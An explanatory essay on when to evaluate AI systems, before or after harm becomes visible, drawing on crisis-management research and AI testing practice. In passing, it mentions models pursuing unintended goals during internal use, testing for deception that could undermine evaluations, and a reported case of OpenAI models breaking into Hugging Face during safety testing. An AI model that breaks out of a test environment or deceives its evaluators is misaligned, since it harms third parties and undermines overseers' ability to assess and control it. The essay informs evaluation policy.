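# When to evaluate AI systems: before or after harm becomes visible

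## What counts as an early or a late evaluation?

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test, or a broader assessment that draws on such tests, used to learn what the system can do and what harm might follow. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations all run evaluations. Most evaluations concern general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from huge amounts of data and can be used for many different tasks. Developers do not build in each skill separately and have trouble predicting which skills a new model will have, so they have to test for them.

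An evaluation is early if it happens before anyone comes to harm, and late if it happens afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. The timing of evaluations is part of this dilemma because testing is one of the few ways to gather evidence about a harm that has not yet happened.

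### Capability, risk, safeguards and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a format it uses widely, in which testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. A pass is evidence of hacking skill but does not show how much hacking will follow.

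That second matter belongs to risk evaluation, which assesses how likely and how severe harm from a system is, given its capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and use. Suppose two companies have models with identical scores on a hacking test. One company sells access to anonymous customers, and the other lets only a few dozen vetted security engineers use its model. The risk probably differs even though the capability is the same. To turn a test score into an assessment of risk, evaluators need an account of the steps by which a skill could lead to damage. UK AISI holds that nobody can make such an assessment from test results without detailed work of this kind.

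Safeguards are measures that developers add to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. A risk evaluation has to include the safeguards and assess how easily a determined user could get around them. Testers who want to know the underlying capability often bypass the safeguards.

The result also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A model might fail a hacking task when a tester describes it once in plain words, then solve it when the tester provides a tool for running code and allows twenty attempts. Testers also reword instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or build software around it that gives it internet access and feeds its own output back to it. UK AISI concedes that it is still far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated outsider might. A low score is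 therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Diagnostic and comprehensive evaluation

A diagnostic evaluation is a quick, inexpensive test that shows whether a particular risk needs closer study, but not how large the risk is. A comprehensive evaluation tries to determine the size of the risk, and is slow and expensive because it combines many methods, most of which need people.

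*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, describes a tradeoff between speed and depth. Testers can run automated tests, such as a bank of science questions scored by machine, fairly quickly, but these often give only a partial view of what a model can do. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, goes deeper. So do human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help and researchers compare the results. By the Forum's estimates, developers can finish a mostly automated comparison with earlier models within days. Tests of specific skills an attacker would need to cause serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results are worrying. The Forum considers full simulations of a threat so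 demanding that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

The two kinds of evaluation therefore work best in sequence, using the quick test to decide where to run the comprehensive one. UK AISI has organised its own testing in tiers on this principle. Either kind can be early or late. A developer could run a ten-minute test for the first time a year after release, or begin a long study of a risk before training the model that might pose it. In practice, comprehensive evaluations tend to happen late, because they require a nearly finished model and take weeks to run. However, Axios (2026) reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers now get only days with a model before its release.

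### The life of a model

Developers can estimate how a model will perform before they train it by training smaller models, measuring how performance rises with computing power, and extrapolating. These forecasts are rough, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a standard test will translate into real-world capability, although a sharp break from the historical pattern is still informative.

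Training comes next. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and can test these too. A checkpoint may score badly only because it has not yet had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions, so a poor result at this stage is less reliable than a good one.

Once the model is finished, the company usually starts using it internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They treat this as a separate stage, in which the system is already performing tasks and producing value. The company may then release the model publicly and update it afterwards. It may connect the model to web search, let it read longer documents, or let customers train it further for their own purposes, and each of these changes can alter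 what the model can do.

### The course of a harm

The second timeline follows the harm, which at first is only possible. The OECD, in *Name it to tame it*, calls an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful an "AI hazard", and reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers acted while the harm was still only possible, releasing new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

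The first cases of harm come next, and they may go unnoticed. A break-in that an attacker planned with a model's help looks much like any other break-in until someone investigates. At this point there may be only a weak signal, an early and ambiguous sign of a problem whose nature and size are still unclear. Harm becomes visible when people outside the developer have noticed it and attributed it to the system. By then, the damage may have been going on for months. Finally, the harm may become widespread and hard to undo. The OECD wants definitions to capture both scale and reversibility, among other dimensions of harm.

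Harms move through these stages at different speeds. Fraud might grow case by case for a year, whereas the harm from a single attack on a power grid could go from possible to widespread in an afternoon. The Frontier Model Forum makes this distinction for releases that a developer can quickly modify, saying that releasing, monitoring and correcting helps much more against risks that escalate gradually than against sudden, severe harm.

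### Why "before release" is not "before harm"

For a car or a child's toy, the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, because the main danger is to the customer, who has to buy the product first. METR, an independent organisation that tests models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this comparison does not hold for powerful AI, which can cause harm without being released. Someone may steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and so obtain the model itself. Employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, during internal use or even during training. A company can stop using a model, but ending its training does not by itself remove the risk of theft. METR still regards testing before release as necessary, but wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier as well, at the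 latest before widespread internal use.

According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that develop them before anyone else has them. Kwon and Casper add that these internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change experimental code or launch training runs. Harm at this stage would also be slow to become visible, because an internal system doesn't attract the user complaints, outside researchers and journalists that a public product does, and outsiders depend on the company to disclose problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during safety testing, so the risk is no longer hypothetical. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius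 Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quoted.

That claim is too sweeping if it covers every risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can assess it closer to the release date. It would test earlier for autonomous action, deception that could undermine the tests themselves, and skills that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated adversary obtained the weights.

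Harm can also occur long after release. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools published later, even though the model has not changed. UK AISI therefore favours further testing when a developer adds features to a system and when outsiders discover new ways to draw out its capabilities. An evaluation two years after release could still be early for a harm that only a new tool makes possible.

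The release date is a poor marker of whether an evaluation is early or late. An evaluation is early if it takes place before any harm has occurred, and late if it begins after the harm has become visible. If harm has occurred but nobody has noticed it yet, an evaluation is too late for the first victims but may still be in time for everyone else.

### One imagined model on both timelines

Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at finding flaws in widely used software. The months and durations below are invented.

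| Month | Life of the model | Course of the harm | Evaluation that could fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forecast from smaller models | Not yet possible | Diagnostic: extrapolate from small models' scores on short hacking tasks |
| 4 | Training checkpoint | Possible, for instance through theft | Diagnostic: run automated hacking tasks |
| 6 | Finished model | Possible | Comprehensive: experts test the model with the best available tools and review its safeguards |
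| 7 | Use inside the company | Possible | Diagnostic: repeat the tasks with the permissions that staff will give the model |
| 10 | Public release | Possible | Comprehensive: finish any open study before outsiders get access |
| 12 | First update | First break-ins, which nobody links to the model | Diagnostic: repeat the tasks on the updated system |
| 16 | Later updates | Visible | Comprehensive: begin a full study under public pressure |
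| 20 | Later updates | Widespread; victims cannot recover stolen data | Comprehensive: measure the damage and test the remedies |

The company can set some of these moments in advance. A trigger point is an event or date, such as the start of internal use, at which the company must run an evaluation. Some laws and company policies include trigger points. The company can also set an alert threshold, a test result below the dangerous level that prompts closer study or preparation.

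Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. If the test at month 4 gives a warning, the lead time before the first break-ins at month 12 is eight months. If a comprehensive study then takes one month, seven remain. The company is considering three measures: retraining the model on different data (five months), helping software makers to repair the flaws (four months) and building a better filter (one month). All three can be ready in time. If the first warning comes at month 9 instead, two months remain after the study, and only the filter will be ready. The available responses at a given moment are the measures that people can still carry out and that would still work. At month 16 the company can still withdraw the model, which stops further attacks through its own service but does not help those who have already lost data.

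The company partly controls its lead time. Postponing the release from month 10 to month 14 would give it four more months before these break-ins, because they depended on public access, but the delay would not help against a thief who copied the weights in month 5.

A warning may be wrong. Suppose developers give the same inexpensive test to 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags 9 of the 10, so its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags, is 90%. It also flags 18 of the 90 harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Two in three of its 27 alarms are therefore false. An alarm would be poor grounds for cancelling a model, but the test may be quite good for deciding which models to evaluate comprehensively. Developers would run 27 comprehensive evaluations instead of 100, though they would miss one dangerous model.

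With different invented numbers, waiting would look harmless. If every useful response took a week, a warning at month 9 would be as useful as one at month 4. So the case for early evaluation depends on facts about real systems and institutions. Does starting an evaluation late leave developers and governments with fewer possible responses? What would an early test involve, if it has to be cheap enough to repeat and accurate enough to act on? And what does research on crises, much of it older than modern AI, add about when to diagnose a problem?

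## What does crisis-management research say about when to diagnose?

Crisis management is the study of how organisations and governments prevent, handle and recover from disasters. Researchers have developed the field since the 1970s, mostly by studying industrial accidents, business failures and wars, so very little of it concerns AI. Many of them recommend investigating a problem while the signs are still ambiguous, and starting with responses that need few resources and are easy to undo. This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from disasters that researchers chose because they had happened. Also, according to one well-known theory, investigating a crisis can make it worse.

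Christine Pearson and Judith Clair tried to combine the field's many definitions in *Reframing Crisis Management*, a 1998 article that Boin reprinted in *Crisis Management* (2008). They define an organisational crisis as an unlikely but very damaging situation that important stakeholders see as a threat to the organisation's survival and experience as a threat to themselves. Its cause, its effects and the way to resolve it are unclear, and people believe they must decide quickly.

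Under this definition, a crisis is something that happens to the organisation. Pearson and Clair give the example of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Some financial analysts could call Exxon's handling of the spill a success, because the company could afford the costs, and they were lower than the cost of preparing with double-hulled ships and fitness checks for commanders. An AI developer could make the same calculation about a harm that falls mostly on people outside the company. A diagnosis may then come early enough to save the company but too late to protect those people.

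### What people can still do at each stage

Steven Fink, a consultant who worked on the response to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, divided crises into four stages in a 1986 book. He named the first the prodromal stage, after the medical word for early symptoms. In this stage something is wrong but has not yet done serious damage, and managers can still prevent the crisis. In the acute stage the damage is under way, and they can only limit it, for instance by controlling where and how fast it spreads. The chronic stage brings repairs, investigations and lawsuits, and may last for years. In the final stage the organisation returns to normal. For an AI developer, the prodromal stage would include the time when staff have measured a dangerous skill in a model and nobody outside the company knows.

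Ian Mitroff, a management scholar, worked with Pearson on a model with five phases: detecting signals, preparing and preventing, containing the damage, recovering, and learning. The second phase is its main addition, and it matters because containment depends on work done before the crisis. Engineers can't design a gas scrubber while gas is escaping, and an AI company would struggle to work out how to withdraw a model from thousands of business customers on the day it needs to.

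Pearson and Clair describe good and bad outcomes for several of these phases. In signal detection, the best outcome is that people notice the signals early enough to choose a suitable response. A middling outcome is that the organisation goes on alert, and the worst is that everyone ignores the signals. Containment succeeds fully if the damage stays inside the organisation and injures no one. Learning succeeds if people apply the lessons to the next incident, and fails if they repeat their mistakes.

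In *Crisis management*, Kash and Darling (1998) divide the work into prevention, diagnosis and intervention. They accept that a crisis can occur however carefully a company watches its surroundings, and they conclude that acknowledging the crisis and communicating with stakeholders matter as much as planning. Even an early diagnosis won't lead to intervention if no executive will acknowledge it.

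These models put the advice in a sensible order, but they are not experimental findings, and managers would find it hard to use them to tell how much time is left. A strange reading on a gauge belongs to the warning stage only if a crisis follows, and the person looking at the gauge cannot yet know whether one will.

### How warnings build up unnoticed

The sociologist Barry Turner studied the period before the damage in more detail in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), which examined the public inquiries into three disasters. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses and killed 144 people. At Hixon in England in 1968, a train hit a slow road transporter on a level crossing. In 1973, a fire killed about 50 people at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man.

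*Barry Turner*, a review of Turner's work, sets out the common sequence he described. People start with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions based on them. Next comes the incubation period, which can last for years, when events that contradict those beliefs pile up and nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Eventually something happens that people cannot ignore, the damage begins and rescuers respond. Afterwards, often through an inquiry, people revise their beliefs about the hazard.

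The Aberfan disaster had a long incubation period. According to an article for the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016), another waste heap had slid at Cilfynydd, about 8 km away, in 1939, and the official tribunal devoted almost 100 pages of its report to earlier slides. The National Coal Board had nevertheless failed to recognise these slides as a serious threat.

Turner found that the disasters had several causes in common. Institutions held rigid beliefs and disregarded complaints from outsiders, and a more obvious hazard sometimes acted as a decoy. At Hixon, the people moving the transporter worried that its tall load might touch the overhead electric wires, and gave less thought to whether it could cross before a train came. AI developers could face decoys too. A company that has spent months testing whether its model helps with biological weapons may feel it has dealt with safety,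 and pay little attention to what the model can do with its permissions inside the company.

Turner's account supports early diagnosis, since preventing a disaster requires acting during the incubation period. On his account, early diagnosis is also hard, because people choose their tests according to what they believe is dangerous, and during incubation some of those beliefs are wrong. Quick tests could come back clean for years while the real problem grew. Listening to outsiders can partly help, because they do not share all of the institution's beliefs. In Aberfan, local people had complained about the waste heaps before the slide.

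Often, though, the danger is visible. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's concept, notes that people may know about the factors behind a disaster but neglect them or accept them as inevitable. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call such threats "creeping crises", which they define as threats to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develop over time and across places, are foreshadowed by smaller events, receive varying attention, and are never adequately dealt with by the authorities.

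Boin and colleagues distinguish how a threat grows from how attention to it grows, because the two can happen years apart. AIDS killed many Americans in the early 1980s, but on their account the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of the disease in 1985. Dutch experts had warned about organised crime for years before an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum in Amsterdam in September 2019. Politicians called for a broad response the next day.

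A slow threat gives authorities time to act, and Boin and colleagues see this as reason for some optimism, provided the authorities realise the time is limited. A partial success can waste that time, because attention fades once officials have dealt with a symptom, while the threat keeps growing. An AI company that blocks one method of misuse after a bad news story might have a quiet month and no longer feel pressure to examine the skill that made the misuse possible.

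The concept also covers two kinds of threat that need different remedies. A test can reveal a threat that nobody has noticed, but another test adds little when everyone can see the threat and nobody deals with it. Antibiotic resistance, one of the cases that Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard collected in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, is mostly the second kind, because doctors know about it and keep overprescribing. The argument for early evaluation is therefore strongest for threats that people have overlooked.

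### Acting on a vague warning

If early signs are ambiguous, people need a way to act before they know exactly what they face. Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of strategic management, proposed one after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the companies surprised by the oil crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Such planning needs precise information, so a company must either wait for that information and keep being surprised, or accept vague information and be unable to write a proper plan. He proposed that the company instead ask what it can usefully do with what it already knows.

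The company begins by working out how much it knows. Ansoff distinguished five levels of knowledge, from a bare sense that something is coming to a calculation of what each response would achieve. At the lowest level, it makes sense for the company to improve its awareness by watching the outside world more closely and finding its own weak points. A little later, it can make itself more flexible, for instance by holding resources in reserve or avoiding dependence on a single market. Once it understands both the threat and the possible remedies, it can act directly against the threat.

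The table applies these levels to the imagined company whose model turned out to be good at finding software flaws. The AI steps are invented.

| What the company knows | Kind of response that makes sense | What the imagined AI company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Something may be changing | Awareness | Run hacking tests more often and check who has access to the model's weights |
| Where the threat comes from | Awareness and the first flexible measures | Test this skill in every new checkpoint and avoid announcing a release date |
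| How serious it is and roughly when it will arrive | Flexibility | Reserve engineers and computing power for safeguards, and contact software makers |
| Which responses would work | First direct action | Begin retraining the model, repairing flaws and building a filter |
| What each response would cost and achieve | Full plan with a budget | Choose among the measures and decide whether to postpone the release |

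Finally, the company compares the time until the threat arrives with the time each response takes. In the imagined case, retraining took five months and a filter took one. The company can wait for fairly good evidence before it builds the filter, but if it waits as long to start retraining, it will run out of time. People therefore have to start preparing slower remedies on weaker evidence.

In a later article, Ansoff (1980) compared periodic planning with systems that respond to signals as they arrive, one built for strong signals and another for weak ones. In AI testing, a yearly review would miss a skill that appears in February and matters by June. *Preparation, Not Prediction*, a 2026 article on his legacy, reads his work as a case for being ready to detect and respond to change rather than for forecasting it. On this reading, a weak signal is useful even if nobody can say what it means,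 as long as it prompts some preparation that takes little effort.

The scheme works best when knowledge improves in steps, but with some threats most of those steps never happen. A company might go from a vague worry to a major attack in a weekend, without ever having both enough knowledge to prepare and enough time to do it. Small responses can also become an excuse for avoiding large ones, as when a company looks busy because it runs more tests every month but never decides anything.

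Governments trying to prevent wars face the same difficulty. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, report that specialists agree prevention needs early warning to have any chance. They explain that leaders often fail to act on early warnings because these are ambiguous, and a leader who responds may use money and political support to avert a war that was never going to happen. By the time the warning is clear, the milder and cheaper options are often gone. The Collingridge dilemma is a similar problem with technology, which is hardest to control once its effects are plain. Like Ansoff, George and Holl favour modest first steps, such as collecting more information and reviewing contingency plans.

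Researchers have become much better at forecasting political instability, but the people who build early-warning systems still complain that decision makers rarely use them. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. US intelligence agencies correctly identified the likely invasion and its timing, the government published much of what they knew, and the CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The article, written by someone involved at the time, argues that the policy response was less clear and less urgent than the warning.

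In a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations, Paul Stares says that people who study such episodes usually separate failures of intelligence from failures of policy response. An early evaluation can fix a failure of intelligence, but a failure of policy response needs other remedies, including commitments that people make before they know the result.

### When diagnosis does damage

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, disagreed with Ansoff's assumption that gathering information is safe. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), he argued that people work out what a crisis is by acting and seeing what happens, and that their actions also change the crisis. They face a tradeoff between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion."

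Weick's main example is the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. According to the plant's manual, operators who could not stop a leak should move the gas into a spare tank. For anything else, its guidance was that the situation would determine the right action and that operators would learn from experience. Weick objected that operators often cannot know the right action until they have tried one, and in a chemical plant the attempt may make the leak worse.

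AI testing carries the same danger. An attempt to learn about dangerous behaviour ended in a real attack when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators take the kind of exploratory action that worried Weick when they give a model tools, internet access and a difficult hacking target.

Weick still did not recommend waiting, because he expected people who are reluctant to act to understand less and make more errors. He also thought that errors are less likely to grow if people understand them fully and quickly. Action changes a crisis most when it is forceful and the situation is unclear, and least when it is tentative and the situation is well structured. This favours small tests in sealed-off systems, which evaluators can run early and stop easily. A company that starts investigating only after harm is visible will have to take large steps in a confused situation, while customers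 are still using the model.

Weick also gave a reason to diagnose before people have committed themselves. When people make a choice that is public, voluntary and hard to reverse, they look for reasons to justify it, and in time they stop questioning those reasons. Bhopal's managers had announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. Weick thought the announcement encouraged people to take safety for granted while conditions got worse. The managers later disconnected the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and justified this as a fairly safe way to save money. An AI company makes a similar commitment when it announces a release date or tells journalists that a model is safe, and its staff may then be slow to accept a bad test result.

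Weick also argues that people tend to notice problems they think they can solve and overlook the rest. The Bhopal plant had cut its operating staff from 12 to 6 people per shift, which left fewer people to walk around, hear the tank rumbling and do something about it. Finding a problem early keeps more responses available, which is the usual argument for early diagnosis. If Weick is right, having responses ready also makes people more willing to find the problem. An AI company with no practical way to restrict a finished model may not look very hard for reasons to restrict it.

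### Why people miss the signals

In *Organizational Disasters*, Choo (2008) describes how organisations filter out warnings during the incubation period or fail to recognise them. A warning may not fit what people already believe, they may see it but deny that it matters, or the organisation's structure may keep it from those who could act on it. Another difficulty is noise, the mass of irrelevant information that surrounds a signal. Noise is central to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor. She argued that American officials had plenty of relevant intelligence but could not pick it out from everything else.

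Noise and blocked reporting both contributed to the surprise of 11 September 2001. US agencies received a flood of reports about al-Qaeda that summer, most of which pointed to attacks abroad. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The CIA knew that two al-Qaeda members, who later became hijackers, had probably entered the country, but it was slow to tell the FBI. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that nobody had connected these facts. A complete diagnosis would have required people in several offices to share what they knew.

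Denial is harder to document, but Pearson and Clair cite a finding by Thierry Pauchant and Mitroff that people in crisis-prone organisations were seven times as likely to use defence mechanisms such as denial and grandiosity as people in well-prepared ones. Pearson and Clair add that executives who believe their organisation is invulnerable will not spend money to prepare it for a crisis. Written procedures do not necessarily help, and may give a false impression of readiness if neither the executives nor the wider culture supports them.

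Part of the problem at Barings, a British merchant bank, was that the warning looked like good news. Nick Leeson, a trader in the bank's Singapore office, hid his losses in a secret account and reported large profits from trading that his managers believed to be almost free of risk. He also ran the office that settled his own trades, which made the losses easier to hide. In 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned of the danger of giving one person both jobs and recommended separating them, but he kept control of both. *Early-warning-signals management* (1998) uses the case to test a framework of the causes of crises, and emphasises the organisation's failure to notice and act on early-warning signals.

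According to the official inquiry, the hidden losses at Barings stood at £2 million at the end of 1992, £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. In 1992, the bank could have absorbed the loss and dismissed the trader, Nick Leeson. By the end of 1994, the loss would have been painful but perhaps survivable. Two months later, nothing the bank could do would have saved it. The bank might have caught the problem inexpensively in 1992 by having someone independent of Leeson compare his reports with its actual positions.

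But those managers had reasons for their beliefs. High reported profits are usually real, and most delays in carrying out audit recommendations are not followed by a bank's collapse. Whether a more careful manager would have seen the problem is harder to judge than it seems from the story.

### How far to trust the cases

People who know how something ended struggle to imagine not knowing. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by having people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, and varied which one. They rated the outcome they were given as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Researchers who study Bhopal or Barings know the outcome before they start, and so did the investigators whose inquiries they rely on.

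Turner recognized part of this difficulty when he observed that a disaster grows out of an ill-structured problem, which the recommendations of a public inquiry then turn into a well-structured one. The Aberfan report gathers the earlier slides under one heading, but an engineer at the coal board in 1960 would have had to find records of them among thousands of other documents, without knowing to look for them.

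Another problem is that most studies in this field begin with a disaster and work backwards to the warning signs. Suppose, to invent a number, that in 1994 there were 200 trading offices in which one person both traded and settled the trades, and that one of them ruined its bank. A researcher who studied only that bank would see a clear warning, even though the same sign was followed by ruin in only one of the 200 offices. To judge a warning sign, researchers also need the cases in which it appeared and nothing happened. These are hard to find, since complete success in crisis management is, as Pearson and Clair put it, by definition invisible.

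*Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* (Jentleson, 1999) chose its cases more carefully, comparing ten conflicts after the Cold War. They include failures of prevention, such as Rwanda, and successes, such as Macedonia, where the United Nations stationed peacekeepers before any war had begun. This makes it harder to argue that prevention never works. But ten cases cannot show how often it works, and nobody can be sure that Macedonia would have gone to war without the peacekeepers.

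A single disaster can also support more than one lesson. In 1988 Weick used Bhopal to show how people's efforts to understand a crisis can worsen it. In *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster* (2010), he put more weight on how little people there had doubted or updated their ideas, and concluded that their limited exploration had prolonged the crisis. Neither account is unreasonable, but Weick could revise his theory this far without new events, so a single case cannot confirm it.

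Hindsight undermines the field's claim that the signals were obvious and that competent people would have acted on them, but not its claim that early signs are ambiguous, since the signs were probably even less clear at the time than they look now. This ambiguity still gives fairly good reason to begin with steps that take few resources, but it makes drastic action on a first warning hard to justify. False alarms also reduce trust, which is a further reason against drastic action.

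### What carries over to AI

The findings about organisations apply most directly to AI, because they don't depend on how the technology works and AI developers are organisations with executives, deadlines and separate departments. A researcher who sees a strange result during training may have no contact with the people who decide on the release, much as the FBI agent in Phoenix had little contact with his colleagues in Minneapolis. The pressure to justify a public commitment is likely to be at least as strong in a company racing its competitors as in a loss-making chemical plant.

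The difficulty of detecting signals applies less to AI evaluation. Most of the people in these studies had to wait for a signal to appear and then recognise it. AI evaluators can produce one deliberately by giving a model a dangerous task under controlled conditions before anyone relies on it. They can also give every new model the same task and record in advance what they expect a good or bad score to predict. If they keep the results for models that turned out to be harmless, they can estimate a false-alarm rate, which crisis researchers can hardly ever do. AI testing could avoid much of the hindsight problem, but only if evaluators record these predictions and results from the start.

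Turner's timescale may not apply either. Incubation can last for years, and almost 27 years passed between the slide at Cilfynydd and the one at Aberfan. AI developers may release several models in a year, and one version may have a skill that the previous one lacked. The steps of a graduated response would then have to fit into weeks, and some might have to happen before there is any signal.

The advice to contain a crisis also assumes that someone controls its source. The managers of a chemical plant can shut it down. An AI developer can withdraw its own model, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied or prevent a competitor from releasing a model with the same capability. In this respect, AI companies are closer to the governments George and Holl discuss, which have to influence others they do not control. A diagnosis that only one company knows about may therefore have limited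 use.

Finally, some accidents may be impossible to predict by testing. Pearson and Clair summarise the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that no designer imagined. If this is true of AI systems, evaluators who test a model by itself will miss failures that arise from interactions between the model, the surrounding software and its users. Testing in realistic settings would catch some of these. The rest would require measures that work without a diagnosis, such as limiting what a system can access and keeping the means to shut it off.

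## Why would waiting for visible harm leave fewer responses?

Waiting leaves fewer responses when a harm is hard to undo or grows faster than people can react. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or go back and measure how common a problem was before a product came out. When a harm is small and easy to reverse, though, waiting does little damage and gives evaluators better information. Testing early may then do more harm than it prevents, by causing false alarms and needless restrictions.

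### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in England, described the difficulty in a 1980 book. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they cannot foresee what it will do. Once its effects are clear, companies, households and laws have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended small steps and flexible designs, so that people could discover mistakes while correcting them was still practical. He did not want societies to block every technology until someone had proved it safe.

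Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the dilemma to AI testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Early evaluation gives a less accurate picture of the risks but lets developers change more of the system. Weidinger and colleagues thought the dilemma might be milder for software, because developers can update a product after release at some cost. They recommended testing at several points, from planning through public use, and complained that developers often tested too late to prevent avoidable harm. Testing has since become more routine.

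Evaluators also know more at the start than Collingridge's account might suggest. Weidinger and colleagues point out that, besides testing smaller models, evaluators can examine the training data and study the economic effects of comparable technologies before the new one exists. This evidence is weak, but a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a training run.

They also cite a pattern from safety engineering, where the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. For AI, this probably depends on the fix. If the problem is in the training data, a developer who finds it late may have to retrain the model, but a filter on the model's answers might cost about the same to build before or after release.

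### What delay takes away

The loss of control is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it themselves. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can add a filter, block an abusive customer or switch the model off. A developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and whoever has the copy can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. If a test after release shows that the model helps people plan attacks, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the dangerous one can keep it. The remaining responses are to protect the likely targets and pursue the attackers.

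When a model stays on the developer's servers, options shrink more slowly, as people come to depend on it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Suppose a hospital uses a model to run its appointments. In the first month, the developer could withdraw the model and the staff would go back to the old system. Two years later, the people who knew the old system have left. The developer could still withdraw the model, but doing so would now cause harm because patients would miss operations. Dependence removes fewer options for software than for a motorway, for example, because a corrected version might solve the problem overnight if the fault is in the model and not in the way the hospital uses it.

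Harm may also spread faster than institutions can act. If a fraud claims 100 victims in its first week and the number of new victims doubles every week, a regulator that needs eight weeks to issue an order will face 25,600 new victims in the ninth week. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares this with a pandemic, in which border closures and lockdowns work best before anyone has full information. Authorities know more later, but the same measures may do little by then, which can weaken the argument for strong intervention.

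Kolt and colleagues expect such cascades because many products rely on the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model can appear in all of them at once. Failures in connected systems can also make each other worse, as when a power cut takes down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. Automated break-ins could spread this way, but harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice would probably grow roughly in proportion to the number of people who ask for it.

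A less obvious loss from waiting is the record of how things stood before the harm. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why such records matter, using the example of self-driving cars. US regulators collect crash reports, but crash counts cannot show which company's cars are safer without data on how far the cars drove and in what conditions. One study could attempt to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because it had data from 7.14 million miles driven without a human at the wheel and a benchmark for human drivers.

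The same gap makes it hard to compare the world before and after a release. Suppose that a year after a new voice model comes out, banks report 900 frauds with cloned voices in a month. If nobody counted such frauds before the release, the model may have caused most of them, or the banks may only have started looking. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-generated scams and blackmail as well documented in individual cases but poorly measured overall. Researchers can rebuild some baselines from old bank or police records, but others are harder to recover. For instance, once nearly every programmer works with AI, it will be difficult to measure how quickly people found software flaws without it.

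Sometimes there is no record of a danger because the company avoided writing about it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance that warns companies against describing dangers in emails and reports, since an opposing lawyer could use those documents in court. Someone investigating after the harm may therefore find very little from the months when engineers first noticed a problem.

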